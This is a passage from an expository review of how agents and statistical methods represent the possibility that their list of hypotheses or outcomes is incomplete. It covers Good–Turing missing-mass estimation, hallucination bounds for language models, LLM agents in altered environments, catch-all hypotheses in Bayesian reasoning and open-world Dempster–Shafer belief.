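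The architecture of Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, comes closest to representing incompleteness as such. When a prediction fails, the agent assumes that its knowledge is incomplete. It then either continues its task and investigates later, or stops to experiment, depending on how much the failure matters. This meets all three requirements set out at the start, at least for failures that the agent can observe. Goel and colleagues call the agent's means of representation "a hard limit" on the novelties it can capture through these experiments. Because the agent cannot invent new kinds of representation, it can know that something is missing from its model and still be unable to add it.

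### Language-model agents in altered environments

Large language models have a far wider range of concepts than a Monopoly program, so this limit should matter less for them. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested seven of them as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each task, an automated system examined successful solutions, found an assumption they relied on, and changed the computer so that the assumption no longer held. For example, a folder the solutions wrote to might become read-only. The instructions stayed the same, and the researchers kept an altered task only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once.

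Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. When the instructions for the first set disclosed the change, the agents regained about 72% of the loss. They could handle most of the changes once they knew about them, which suggests that they already had the concepts they needed to do so but had been working from incorrect assumptions.

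Agents often noticed that something was wrong even when they failed to adapt. On the first set, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of their attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker agents more often repeated the approach that had just failed. Another GPT-5.5 model judged these stages, which may have biased the results towards its own style of work, but GPT-5.5 also succeeded more often on the altered tasks, at 74.5% compared with 35.5% for Grok-4.20.

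Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's success on unaltered tasks from 36% to 57%, but on altered ones only from 7% to 11%. When Singh and colleagues replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions, success on new altered tasks rose to between 28% and 30%, with no real loss on unaltered ones. Also training the model to label each step as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised success on altered tasks to 38%. On a harder set of tasks, training with altered tasks raised success from 2.7% to at most 5%. The method can teach a model to expect broken assumptions, but the same automated system produced the altered tasks for both training and testing, so it is unclear how far the skill extends to other kinds of surprise.

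### The argument from evolution

If agents can recover from a novelty without detecting it, they may not need to represent their own ignorance. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument about Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. Biological evolution has no theory of such uncertainty and no foresight, yet it produces organisms that cope with conditions their ancestors never met. Zebra mussels, for example, spread rapidly in the North American Great Lakes after ships carried them from Europe in ballast tanks.

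Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a process they call "diversify-and-filter". Organisms vary, and each variety amounts to a bet on what the future will be like. Varieties that bet wrong die out. The survivors' adaptations create new problems for other species, and every part of an organism can change, including how it learns. Machine learning mostly works by "anticipate-and-train" instead. Designers collect the situations they can foresee, train one system on them, and hope that it generalizes to others.

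They argue that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, makes this worse through its basic assumptions. Its standard goal is to maximize the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward and γ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% as much as an immediate one. Training also usually assumes that the world in which the agent will work is the same as the one in which it learned, and that each episode starts afresh. A robot trained this way may wear out its motors to finish slightly sooner, because the damage never carries over to the next episode.

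Their proposed changes include keeping many different solutions to a task and discarding those that fail unusual tests, letting agents set one another new problems, and presenting training data in chronological order, so that models compete on later data they have not seen. They also suggest using language models to invent unusual training situations, but acknowledge that this is still a form of anticipate-and-train. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues for using both optimization, for well-defined problems, and open-ended search, for problems that nobody has formulated.

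As the analogy implies, a system can be robust without detecting anything. An aeroplane with spare fuel, one of Lehman and colleagues' examples, is safer in many emergencies that nobody predicted. But in evolution, life as a whole is much more robust than any one lineage. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years and then died out. Suppose 500 lineages each have an independent 1% chance of surviving some unforeseen shock. The chance that at least one survives is over 99%, but on average 495 die out. Successful invaders such as the zebra mussel are also a biased sample, since the species that died in ships' ballast tanks or soon after arrival are easy to overlook.

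A company that operates self-driving cars or a hospital's diagnostic system can't accept losses like these. It also usually runs many copies of one system, which tend to fail together, as Lehman and colleagues point out, so it would suffer the failures without the benefit of diversity. Failures in simulation do little harm, but the simulator has to produce the shocks, so a designer must either anticipate them or build a process that generates real surprises. Lehman and colleagues say that creating a simulated world with the lasting inventiveness of natural evolution remains an unsolved problem.

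Animals' responses to unfamiliar situations also weaken the case against representing ignorance. Lehman and colleagues note that animals have evolved surprise, caution and fear, which can signal that a situation is new and restrain what the animal does. Evolution itself represents nothing, but after many deaths it produced animals with these responses, which can stop them before something unfamiliar kills them.

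## Estimating the probability of something never seen before

Caution takes time and leads to missed opportunities, so an agent benefits from knowing how often it will meet something unfamiliar. It can estimate this without knowing what the unfamiliar thing will be. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of outcome not yet observed.

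### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose an ecologist nets 1,000 insects from a stream, and 40 of the species appear exactly once. To estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species, she sets aside each insect in turn and asks whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. The answer is yes if its species appears once in the sample, and no otherwise. That makes 40 insects out of 1,000, or 4%. In general,

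missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

This is the Good–Turing estimate, and a short calculation shows why it works. If a species makes up a share p of the insects, the chance that it appears exactly once among n is n × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the species is absent from the first n − 1 insects and the next one belongs to it. Adding this over all species gives the average missing mass after n − 1 observations, whatever the species are and however many exist.

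The method assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, but it assumes nothing about how common each kind is. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that the method's mean squared error is at most 0.617/n, where n is the number of observations. For 1,000 insects, the typical error is therefore at most 2.5 percentage points. No other method can guarantee a typical error below about 1.6 points.

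An error of that size matters most when the missing mass is small. A kind with a probability of one in a thousand is absent from 37% of samples of 1,000, and if no other kind appears exactly once, the estimate is then zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the source, no method can guarantee a small relative error, even with unlimited data. An agent therefore can't rely on this count alone to tell whether the chance of a new kind of disaster is one in a thousand or one in a million.

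### A reserve that ignores the count

A Bayesian system can instead build the chance of a new kind into its prior. The usual choice is the Dirichlet process, a prior over distributions with unlimited kinds. After n observations, it gives a kind seen m times a probability of m/(n + α) and reserves

α / (n + α)

for everything new. The designer chooses the constant α. With α = 10 and n = 1,000, the reserve is about 1%, whether 40 species appeared once or none did. *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?* (2015) proves that no other prior of this general type ignores both how many kinds have appeared and how often each did.

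| Record | Good–Turing | Dirichlet process, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One insect | 100% | 91% |
| 1,000 insects, 40 species seen once | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000 insects, no species seen once | 0% | 1% |
| Wolf's 20,000 rolls of a die | 0% | 0.05% |

The Dirichlet process gives more sensible estimates when there is little data, and it never assigns zero probability to a new kind. However, it assumes that new kinds become rarer at a fixed rate. With α = 10, it predicts about ten species seen once among 1,000 insects. A record with 40 such species would be very unlikely under that prior, so the 1% estimate is probably too low. If α were about 42, both methods would give 4%.

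A designer can let the system learn α from the data, or use the Pitman–Yor process, which raises the probability reserved for new kinds to (α + σk)/(n + α), where k is the number of kinds seen so far and σ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the 1,000 insects belong to 100 species and σ is 0.3, this again gives about 4%. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) shows that in large samples the Pitman–Yor estimates match a smoothed version of Good–Turing. The Bayesian and counting approaches largely agree when the Bayesian estimate can depend on how varied the observations have been.

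### How far ahead the estimate reaches

The missing mass concerns only the next observation. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer. If Φᵢ is the number of species seen i times, and the second trip is t times as long as the first, the expected number of new species is

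tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

For an equally long trip, this is 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75. The signs alternate because the formula expands e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)), the chance that the first trip misses a species and the second finds it. Here λ is the number of specimens of that species expected on the first trip. Each term of the expansion corresponds to the chance of seeing the species a particular number of times on the first trip, and Corbet's table gives the number of species seen that many times.

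On longer trips the powers of t become too large. At t = 3, the six species that Corbet caught 15 times each would alone add 86 million to the forecast. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, limit this growth by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. Their forecasts work for t up to roughly the logarithm of n, and they prove that no method can extend this range by more than a constant factor. Doubling the range therefore requires squaring the number of observations, for example from a thousand to a million. They score forecasts by squared error, on a scale where always guessing half the maximum number of new kinds scores at worst 0.25. Leaving aside a constant factor, their error with a million observations is 0.001 at t = 2 and 0.25 at t = 10.

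To look further ahead, a forecaster has to assume something about the rare kinds. Like earlier work, Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes that their frequencies follow a power law. The forecast is then K × [(1 + t)ᵃ − 1], where K is the number of kinds seen so far and a is the share of them seen once. For the ecologist's 100 species, 40 of them seen once, another 99,000 insects should include roughly 530 new species. This forecast depends on the power law continuing to hold among species too rare for her to have caught.

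### False statements by language models

A language model can produce statements that were not in its training data, and many of these are false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connects the rate of such errors to the Good–Turing estimate. The paper considers arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, that a model could not work out from any rule. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement of this kind.

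The argument depends on calibration, here in a special sense. Take all the statements that a model produces with some given probability. The model is calibrated if, on average, those statements have the same probability in the source of its training text. Suppose that statements absent from the training data make up 20% of the source. A model that only recited its training data would give them no probability, so it would be miscalibrated. A calibrated model has to give them about 20% in total, but it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. Since the share of facts seen once estimates the missing mass, Kalai and Vempala obtain, with a probability of at least 99%,

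hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. They also construct a calibrated model whose rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be much improved.

The proof assumes that:

- the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source;
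- each document contains at most one fact, and none contains a falsehood;
- far more of the possible statements are false than true;
- given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

The last assumption doesn't hold for arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get sums wrong. They also see no statistical reason for models to make up the titles of articles that the training data mention many times.

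*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only had its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms lower this bound by about one percentage point with a billion training examples and about twelve with a million, so the guarantee is much weaker for small datasets. The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise declines never hallucinates, though it isn't calibrated in this sense. Later training can make a model behave more like such a system, unless the grading rewards guessing.

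Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the requirement of calibration. Under the remaining assumptions, a model that gives any probability to unseen statements almost certainly gives some to false ones. But they define a "fact" as a statement that the source can produce, so a true sentence that could never appear in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia.

Experiments support the predicted direction. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple language models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 records of films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, hallucinations rose from about 0% to about 50%. Hallucinations rose only about half as much as the share of these facts because miscalibration rose too. In further tests, some with larger models, repeating as little as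 5% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and cut hallucination by up to 40%.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that assuming all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also rules out discovery. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If each has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them should make one discovery per error. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct proposals. The missing mass therefore measures how much a model has not seen. How much of what the model says about the unseen is false depends on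 whether it can tell good guesses from bad ones.

### Repeats, changes and mistaken labels

The Good–Turing argument assumes that any observation could equally well have come last. Statisticians call such observations exchangeable. Video frames are not exchangeable. Suppose a camera shows the same object as in the previous frame 90% of the time, and otherwise a random one of a billion objects. An object appears exactly once only if the camera switches to it and immediately away again, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next frame shows a new object is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The true chance is about 10%, because the camera switches that often and practically all of the billion objects are still unseen. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that in cases like this the error persists however long the record is, and develops an estimator that corrects it.

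Double counting has a similar effect. Eriksson mentions surveys of tropical fish in which several divers may report the same animal. A species seen once is then counted as seen twice, which lowers the estimate. If all the animals on an island live in one cave, an expedition finds either all of them or none, so nobody can predict the rest from a count of those found so far.

The estimate also applies only to the source of the past observations, and the next observation may come from a different source. After Wolf's 20,000 rolls, the estimated probability of a new outcome is zero. If someone then swaps in a twelve-sided die, half of the rolls will show one of the six new faces. Even when each of those faces has come up once, the estimate is only 6/20,006, or 0.03%. Using only the latest hundred rolls would make the estimate adjust faster, but the right number of rolls depends on how often the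 world changes.

A person or a program also has to recognize a new kind as new. When the insect classifier labels a leaf as a caddisfly, it adds one more caddisfly to the count, and the estimate stays the same or falls. A novelty detector could help, but its errors would then affect the count. The opposite mistake is to treat every photograph as its own kind because no two are identical, which gives an estimate of 100%.

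*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) defines a new observation by distance rather than identity: it counts as new if it lies further than some radius from all the others. The share of such observations estimates the chance that the next one will also lie that far from the rest. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studies the related chance of landing near a value seen exactly k times, and bounds the error for any definition of "near" fixed in advance. The mathematics works for almost any definition, but it doesn't determine which one is useful. For example, the ecologist could get a much smaller estimate from the same insects by counting families instead of species.

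### A wrong theory with familiar outcomes

Within these limits, the estimate gives an agent a real representation of what its list leaves out. It doesn't identify any particular missing kind, but it rises when more kinds turn up only once, and the agent can act on it, for example by carrying spare fuel or keeping part of its stake in reserve. It covers only further outcomes of a known sort, such as another species or another birthday, and not the possibility that the agent has sorted the outcomes badly or misunderstood what produces them.

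After 1,000 rolls of the die with the magnet, every face has come up many times, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of a new face is zero. That is correct, since the magnet never produces a seventh face, but the agent still assigns the wrong probability to a six on every roll. The predictive check detected the magnet because the agent expected some pairs of rolls without a six, and none appeared. The Good–Turing estimate misses this absence because it is based on how many outcomes have appeared exactly once.

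## Reserving probability for "none of the above"

An agent can allow for its theories being wrong by adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true. Its list of hypotheses then covers every possibility by definition, and the agent can use Bayes' rule to move probability to the catch-all. But to apply the rule, the agent has to know how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true.

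### The argument over "something else"

A post on the Error Statistics blog, *G.A. Barnard*, reprints a discussion published in 1962 in which statisticians argued about this. George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only over a complete list, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else", whose probability may be poorly defined but is usually very small. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for the melting point leaves out some possibilities, such as the metal turning straight into gas or softening gradually like glass. But Bayes' rule still gives a distribution for the melting point, given that there is one, without needing probabilities for the alternatives.

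Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads, given the hypothesis "something else". Nobody can calculate this, because that hypothesis isn't well defined. Dennis Lindley answered that a posterior covers only the hypotheses people have suggested, and that if someone has a brilliant new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis's prior would then be zero one day and positive the next. Lindley said it was never zero, because he might reserve a probability of ε for other hypotheses. Mathematicians normally use ε for tiny quantities, but Barnard remarked that this one could be anything up to one.

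I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which the parties cancel if the condition is false. Barnard didn't think this was enough. Two experimenters may each conclude that their penny has a one-in-three chance of being fair, but if they considered different alternatives, their figures aren't comparable. Likelihoods already show how strongly the data favour one stated hypothesis over another. A probability is also supposed to give the odds of a hypothesis against everything else, and those odds depend on the catch-all.

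In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony made the catch-all part of a theory of scientific inference. Investigators give probabilities to seriously proposed hypotheses and include a catch-all to stay open to others. He suggested not assigning the catch-all a probability.

### Five infected dishes

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, develop Shimony's idea with the example of a food inspector. She orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella with a paper strip. She assumes that the strips are always right, that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and that a careless one infects 20%. All five strips turn positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, for a careless one. If she started with even odds, she is now more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. But the result is strange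 even for a careless kitchen, where the most likely outcome is one infected dish (41%). It then occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated.

Suppose she had given a catch-all a prior of 1% and divided the other 99% equally between her two hypotheses. Its posterior would be

0.01x / [0.01x + 0.495 × (3.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻¹⁰)],

where x is the probability of five positive strips if neither hypothesis is true. The answer depends almost entirely on x:

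| Probability of five positives under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 1/32 | 66% |
| One in a million | Less than 0.01% |

Each of these values matches some way her list could be incomplete. If the strips are contaminated, five positives are certain. If each strip turns positive at random half the time, the probability is 1/32. If the kitchen takes half-hearted precautions and infects about 6% of its dishes, the probability is about one in a million. The correct x is an average over all such possibilities, including those she has never thought of, weighted by how probable each one is. So she can't work out how well the evidence fits the catch-all without thinking of the hypotheses it contains.

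### A catch-all with a definite likelihood

The inspector could choose a likelihood for the catch-all, such as one that makes every number of positives from zero to five equally probable. Five positives would then have a probability of 1/6 under the catch-all, and seeing them would raise the catch-all's own probability from 1% to 91%. A single positive would instead lower it from 1% to 0.7%. This looks like the desired behaviour, since the probability rises after a strange result and falls after an ordinary one.

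But suppose five cooks take turns and one of them never washes his hands, so exactly every fifth dish is infected. The careless-kitchen hypothesis fits this long-run rate of 20% better than a catch-all that gives every rate equal probability. As the inspector tests more dishes, the catch-all's probability keeps shrinking, even though neither of her hypotheses describes this kitchen.

Bayes' rule cannot update the catch-all unless it has a definite likelihood. But a definite likelihood makes it one more listed hypothesis, which detects only the kinds of failure that its likelihood happens to fit. Jaynes's hypothesis of a broken machine and the extra "unseen" class in a classifier have much the same weakness.

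### Leaving the numbers open

Wenmackers and Romeijn choose to do without the numbers. In their "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior τ and its likelihood x stay in the equations as symbols. The posterior for a careless kitchen is then

(1 − τ) × ½ × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ / P(E),

where P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, contains both unknowns. The inspector can't calculate this. But if she divides it by the posterior for a careful kitchen, P(E) and (1 − τ) cancel, and the ratio is 3.2 million to one whatever the catch-all's prior and likelihood are. She can therefore still compare her stated hypotheses with one another.

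The "silent" version drops the symbols and makes every probability conditional on one of the stated hypotheses being true, which is also how Lindley described ordinary practice. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the agent then learns only what to believe if one of those hypotheses is true, and never how probable it is that one of them is.

The surviving ratio is also less useful than it looks, because both of the inspector's hypotheses include the assumption that the strips work. The ratio of 3.2 million to one in favor of a careless kitchen over a careful one applies only if that assumption is true. If the strips are contaminated, the five positives are not evidence about the kitchen, and the odds that it is careless go back to even.

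### Splitting off a new hypothesis

When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she can take probability for the new hypothesis from the catch-all, an operation that the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off":

prior of the old catch-all = prior of contaminated strips + prior of the new, smaller catch-all

The ratios between the older hypotheses stay the same, a principle that decision theorists call reverse Bayesianism.

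The inspector's five strips raise the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour identified in 1980. Scientists often treat facts they already know as support for a new theory. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, gained support in 1915 by explaining an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. But once an agent has learned a fact, it gives that fact a probability of one, and conditioning on it again changes nothing. By this reasoning, the five positives could not support the idea that the strips were contaminated, because the inspector had already taken them into account.

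In the vocal version, she goes back to the time before the first dish, gives contamination the prior it should have had, and recalculates. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, contamination ends up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. If contamination instead starts out 10,000 times less probable than a careless kitchen, the odds end up about three to one against it. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates to set such priors, which here might come from the manufacturer's records of spoiled batches.

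In the silent version, she directly chooses a posterior p for contamination and multiplies the posteriors of the other hypotheses by 1 − p. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that this gives her so much freedom that the old evidence may have no effect. They recommend a hybrid: the agent uses the silent version while its list of hypotheses is fixed and does the vocal calculation whenever it adds a new hypothesis.

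### Too little for later theories, or too much

Earman objected in 1992 that shaving off each new theory's prior from the reserve leaves less for later theories, until a new one starts with almost no probability. If the inspector starts with a reserve of 1% and each new hypothesis is given half of what remains, the tenth gets a prior of about one in 100,000. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that their reserve has no definite size and so cannot run low.

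Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, doubt that a reserve of no definite size can limit anything. They also argue that new theories can keep getting too much probability, which is the reverse of the danger Earman described. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 20 times. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, the exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability of about one in a million. Someone then proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence and that its next toss has a 90% chance of heads. Under this new hypothesis, the sequence has a probability of one. Even with a prior of one in 100,000, the new hypothesis ends up about ten times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis.

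Later tosses will count against that hypothesis, but by then someone may have proposed another. Giving each new hypothesis half the prior of the previous one doesn't help, because one extra toss also halves the probability of the record under the fair-coin hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that an endless series of such hypotheses can keep disturbing the agent's forecasts forever, even though the true hypothesis is on its list. This can happen in both the silent and hybrid versions. If new hypotheses eventually stop arriving and the true one is among those already proposed, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

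Their solution is to set a new hypothesis's likelihood for the old data equal to the probability that the agent itself gave those data as they came in. The new hypothesis therefore starts with a posterior equal to its prior, and only later evidence can change it. With this rule and a limited reserve, once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the agent's forecasts of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities with probability one, even if false hypotheses keep arriving.

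This guarantee has a drawback for the inspector, because under the new rule her five positives don't support contamination at all. If she gives contamination a probability of 1% and nearly all the rest to a careless kitchen, she needs three more positive dishes before contamination becomes the more probable of the two. She would do better to dip a strip in sterile water, since a positive result would refute both of her original hypotheses.

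The rule treats contamination like the made-to-measure coin hypothesis. But anyone could have described contaminated strips in a few words before the first dish arrived, while only a lucky guess could have produced the 20 tosses in advance. A retroactive prior is supposed to reflect that difference, but the person who sets it has already seen the data. An automated system that generates its own hypotheses would have the same difficulty, and it could produce tailored ones very quickly. A convergence guarantee would be more useful to such a system than to an inspector who has one new idea in an afternoon.

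### What an agent can know about the catch-all

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that we can evaluate the catch-all without knowing what it contains. In her example, someone receives a wrapped book and thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems, but has never heard of short stories. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is probably neither. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that the current ones are wrong without having any idea what will replace them.

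Ordinary hypotheses can be as hard to judge as catch-alls. A layperson who hears the names of two theories in fundamental physics understands neither, and even an expert may not know which one the evidence favours. De Canson therefore sees no special defect in catch-alls. She adds that a standard Bayesian cannot avoid them, because anyone who assigns a probability to "a novel or poems" also assigns one to its negation, "something else". On her view, an agent that learns about short stories divides "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still". Its range of possibilities stays the same, but it can now distinguish short stories from the other possibilities in "something else".

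This is a good answer to the claim that a catch-all's probability must always be arbitrary. It helps less with the likelihood, since knowing that a friend has unusual taste gives little idea of how heavy the parcel should be if the book is neither a novel nor poems. Past cases can sometimes make up for this. Suppose the inspector's agency has records of 50 inspections in which every strip turned positive, and in 40 of them the cause was something the inspector had not considered. She could then give her catch-all a posterior of about 80% without estimating x. But this works only if her case resembles the earlier ones and someone eventually found their true causes. If nobody ever thought of the true cause of a case, the records will list a wrong one.

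### When unconceived alternatives deserve weight

The philosopher Kyle Stanford used past cases in this way on a much larger scale. In 2006 he argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after ruling out its known rivals, and later scientists have then come to prefer one that nobody had considered. He concluded that today's fundamental theories probably have equally plausible rivals that nobody has thought of.

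*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts this argument in Bayesian terms. If a missing theory is at least as plausible as the best available one, the catch-all ("none of the above") should be at least as probable as the best available theory. Suppose the best theory and the catch-all each have a probability of 30%, and two known rivals have 20% each. Refuting both rivals raises the best theory to 50%, and eliminating rivals can't raise it further. Evidence against the catch-all is hard to find because it makes no definite predictions. For example, the heliocentric hypothesis, combined with suitable further assumptions, predicts that nearby stars will appear to shift slightly over the year. The negation of this hypothesis predicts no shift if the earth stands still, but predicts one if the earth and the sun both move.

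The paper disputes Stanford's conclusion, arguing that his historical evidence shows at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that any remain to be found in a particular field. Evidence that none remain could build up if a theory survived a long, well-funded search for rivals and fitted well with theories in other fields, though this might take generations.

The paper tentatively prefers to let scientists be more or less optimistic, within reason, rather than require them to withhold confidence until there is evidence that the list is complete. It points out that people who misjudge whether they have considered every alternative will also misjudge which fields have the problem, so a general duty to withhold belief would be hard to follow.

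A criminal court can't wait generations for missing explanations to be found. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, separates whether plausible scenarios are missing from how they would affect the case. A court usually can't judge their effect without knowing what they are, but it may have evidence about whether any are missing. Jellema's criteria include how thorough and open-minded the investigation was, how well the known scenarios explain the facts, and how good the evidence is.

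A thorough search for other explanations doesn't always justify the belief that none are missing. Jellema describes a lazy detective investigating a robbery in which the suspect has confessed and a camera has filmed him. The detective hardly looks for alternatives, but is justified in thinking that none are plausible. In another example, a diligent detective has a suspect for a complicated murder and can't think of another explanation, but there are conflicting witnesses and many loose ends. Despite the careful search, this detective has good reason to suspect that something is missing. Jellema thinks a court with such a reason should not convict.

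This approach treats completeness as a condition for trusting the calculation rather than a term in it. The food inspector could apply it without choosing a value for x. Both of her explanations fit the result badly, and she had never considered a fault in her equipment, so she should not yet rely on her 99.9999%. Much like a failed predictive check, the test justifies holding back a conclusion but doesn't give her a probability to weigh against the harm of leaving the restaurant open another evening.

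### Belief left on the empty set

Philippe Smets's transferable belief model, by contrast, needs no likelihood for the unknown. It builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides an agent's belief into portions called masses and assigns them to sets of hypotheses. A mass on the set "meningitis or concussion" supports the illness being one of the two without favouring either. To combine reports from two independent sources, the theory multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the hypotheses that the two sets share.

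The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a famous example to criticize this theory. One doctor gives a patient's illness a 99% chance of being meningitis and a 1% chance of being a tumour. A second doctor gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. The products are:

| | Second doctor: concussion, 0.99 | Second doctor: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: meningitis, 0.99** | 0.9801, nothing in common | 0.0099, nothing in common |
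| **First doctor: tumour, 0.01** | 0.0099, nothing in common | 0.0001, tumour |

Three of the four products have no hypothesis in common, so their total of 0.9999 goes to the empty set. Dempster's original rule discards this mass and scales up what is left:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two doctors' masses, and K is the conflicting mass, 0.9999. The tumour gets 0.0001/0.0001, or 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

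Smets (1990) distinguishes a closed world, where the list must contain the truth, from an open world, where it may not. In an open world, the 0.9999 stays on the empty set and represents the belief that the patient has something not on the list. He examined these leftover beliefs further in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (1992). *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, also interprets mass on the empty set as belief that none of the listed propositions is true.

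This avoids the absurd diagnosis, and nobody has to guess how an unknown illness would behave. But the mass on the empty set measures conflict between sources, so, like disagreement in an ensemble, it can miss errors that the sources share. If both doctors give meningitis 99% and a tumour 1%, and the patient has an illness that neither has heard of, the empty set gets only about 2%. The mass can also be far too high. If 100 doctors give those same probabilities, the rule puts 63% on the empty set, because each doctor's 1% for a tumour conflicts with the others' 99% for meningitis. So this number can't be the probability that the list is incomplete. Skau and colleagues warn that the model can produce unrepresentative masses if its users aren't careful.

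A strong conflict between the doctors does not by itself show that the true illness is missing from the list, because one of them may simply be wrong. To allow for this, Skau and colleagues describe multiplying a source's masses by its reliability r and moving the remaining 1 − r to the set of all listed hypotheses. If each of Zadeh's doctors has a reliability of 0.9, even Dempster's closed-world rule gives a sensible answer, with about 47% each for meningitis and concussion, 1% for a tumour and 5% undecided.

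The open-world model's warning can also disappear when someone has to make a decision. The model's standard procedure converts the masses into betting probabilities by dropping the mass on the empty set and scaling up the rest. In Zadeh's example, only the tumour has any mass left, so its betting probability is 100% again. To use the 0.9999 on the empty set, a hospital would need a separate rule that applies before the conversion, such as ordering more tests whenever that mass is high.

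## Choosing actions while aware of being unaware

A hospital might order more tests because its list of illnesses may be incomplete, even though it can't describe in advance what it might discover. Decision theory normally compares actions by their expected utility over a list of possible outcomes, so it has no obvious way to value such a discovery. Economists and computer scientists have tried to add one, but they first had to work out how to describe someone who is entirely unaware of a possibility.

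### Why unawareness is not a low probability

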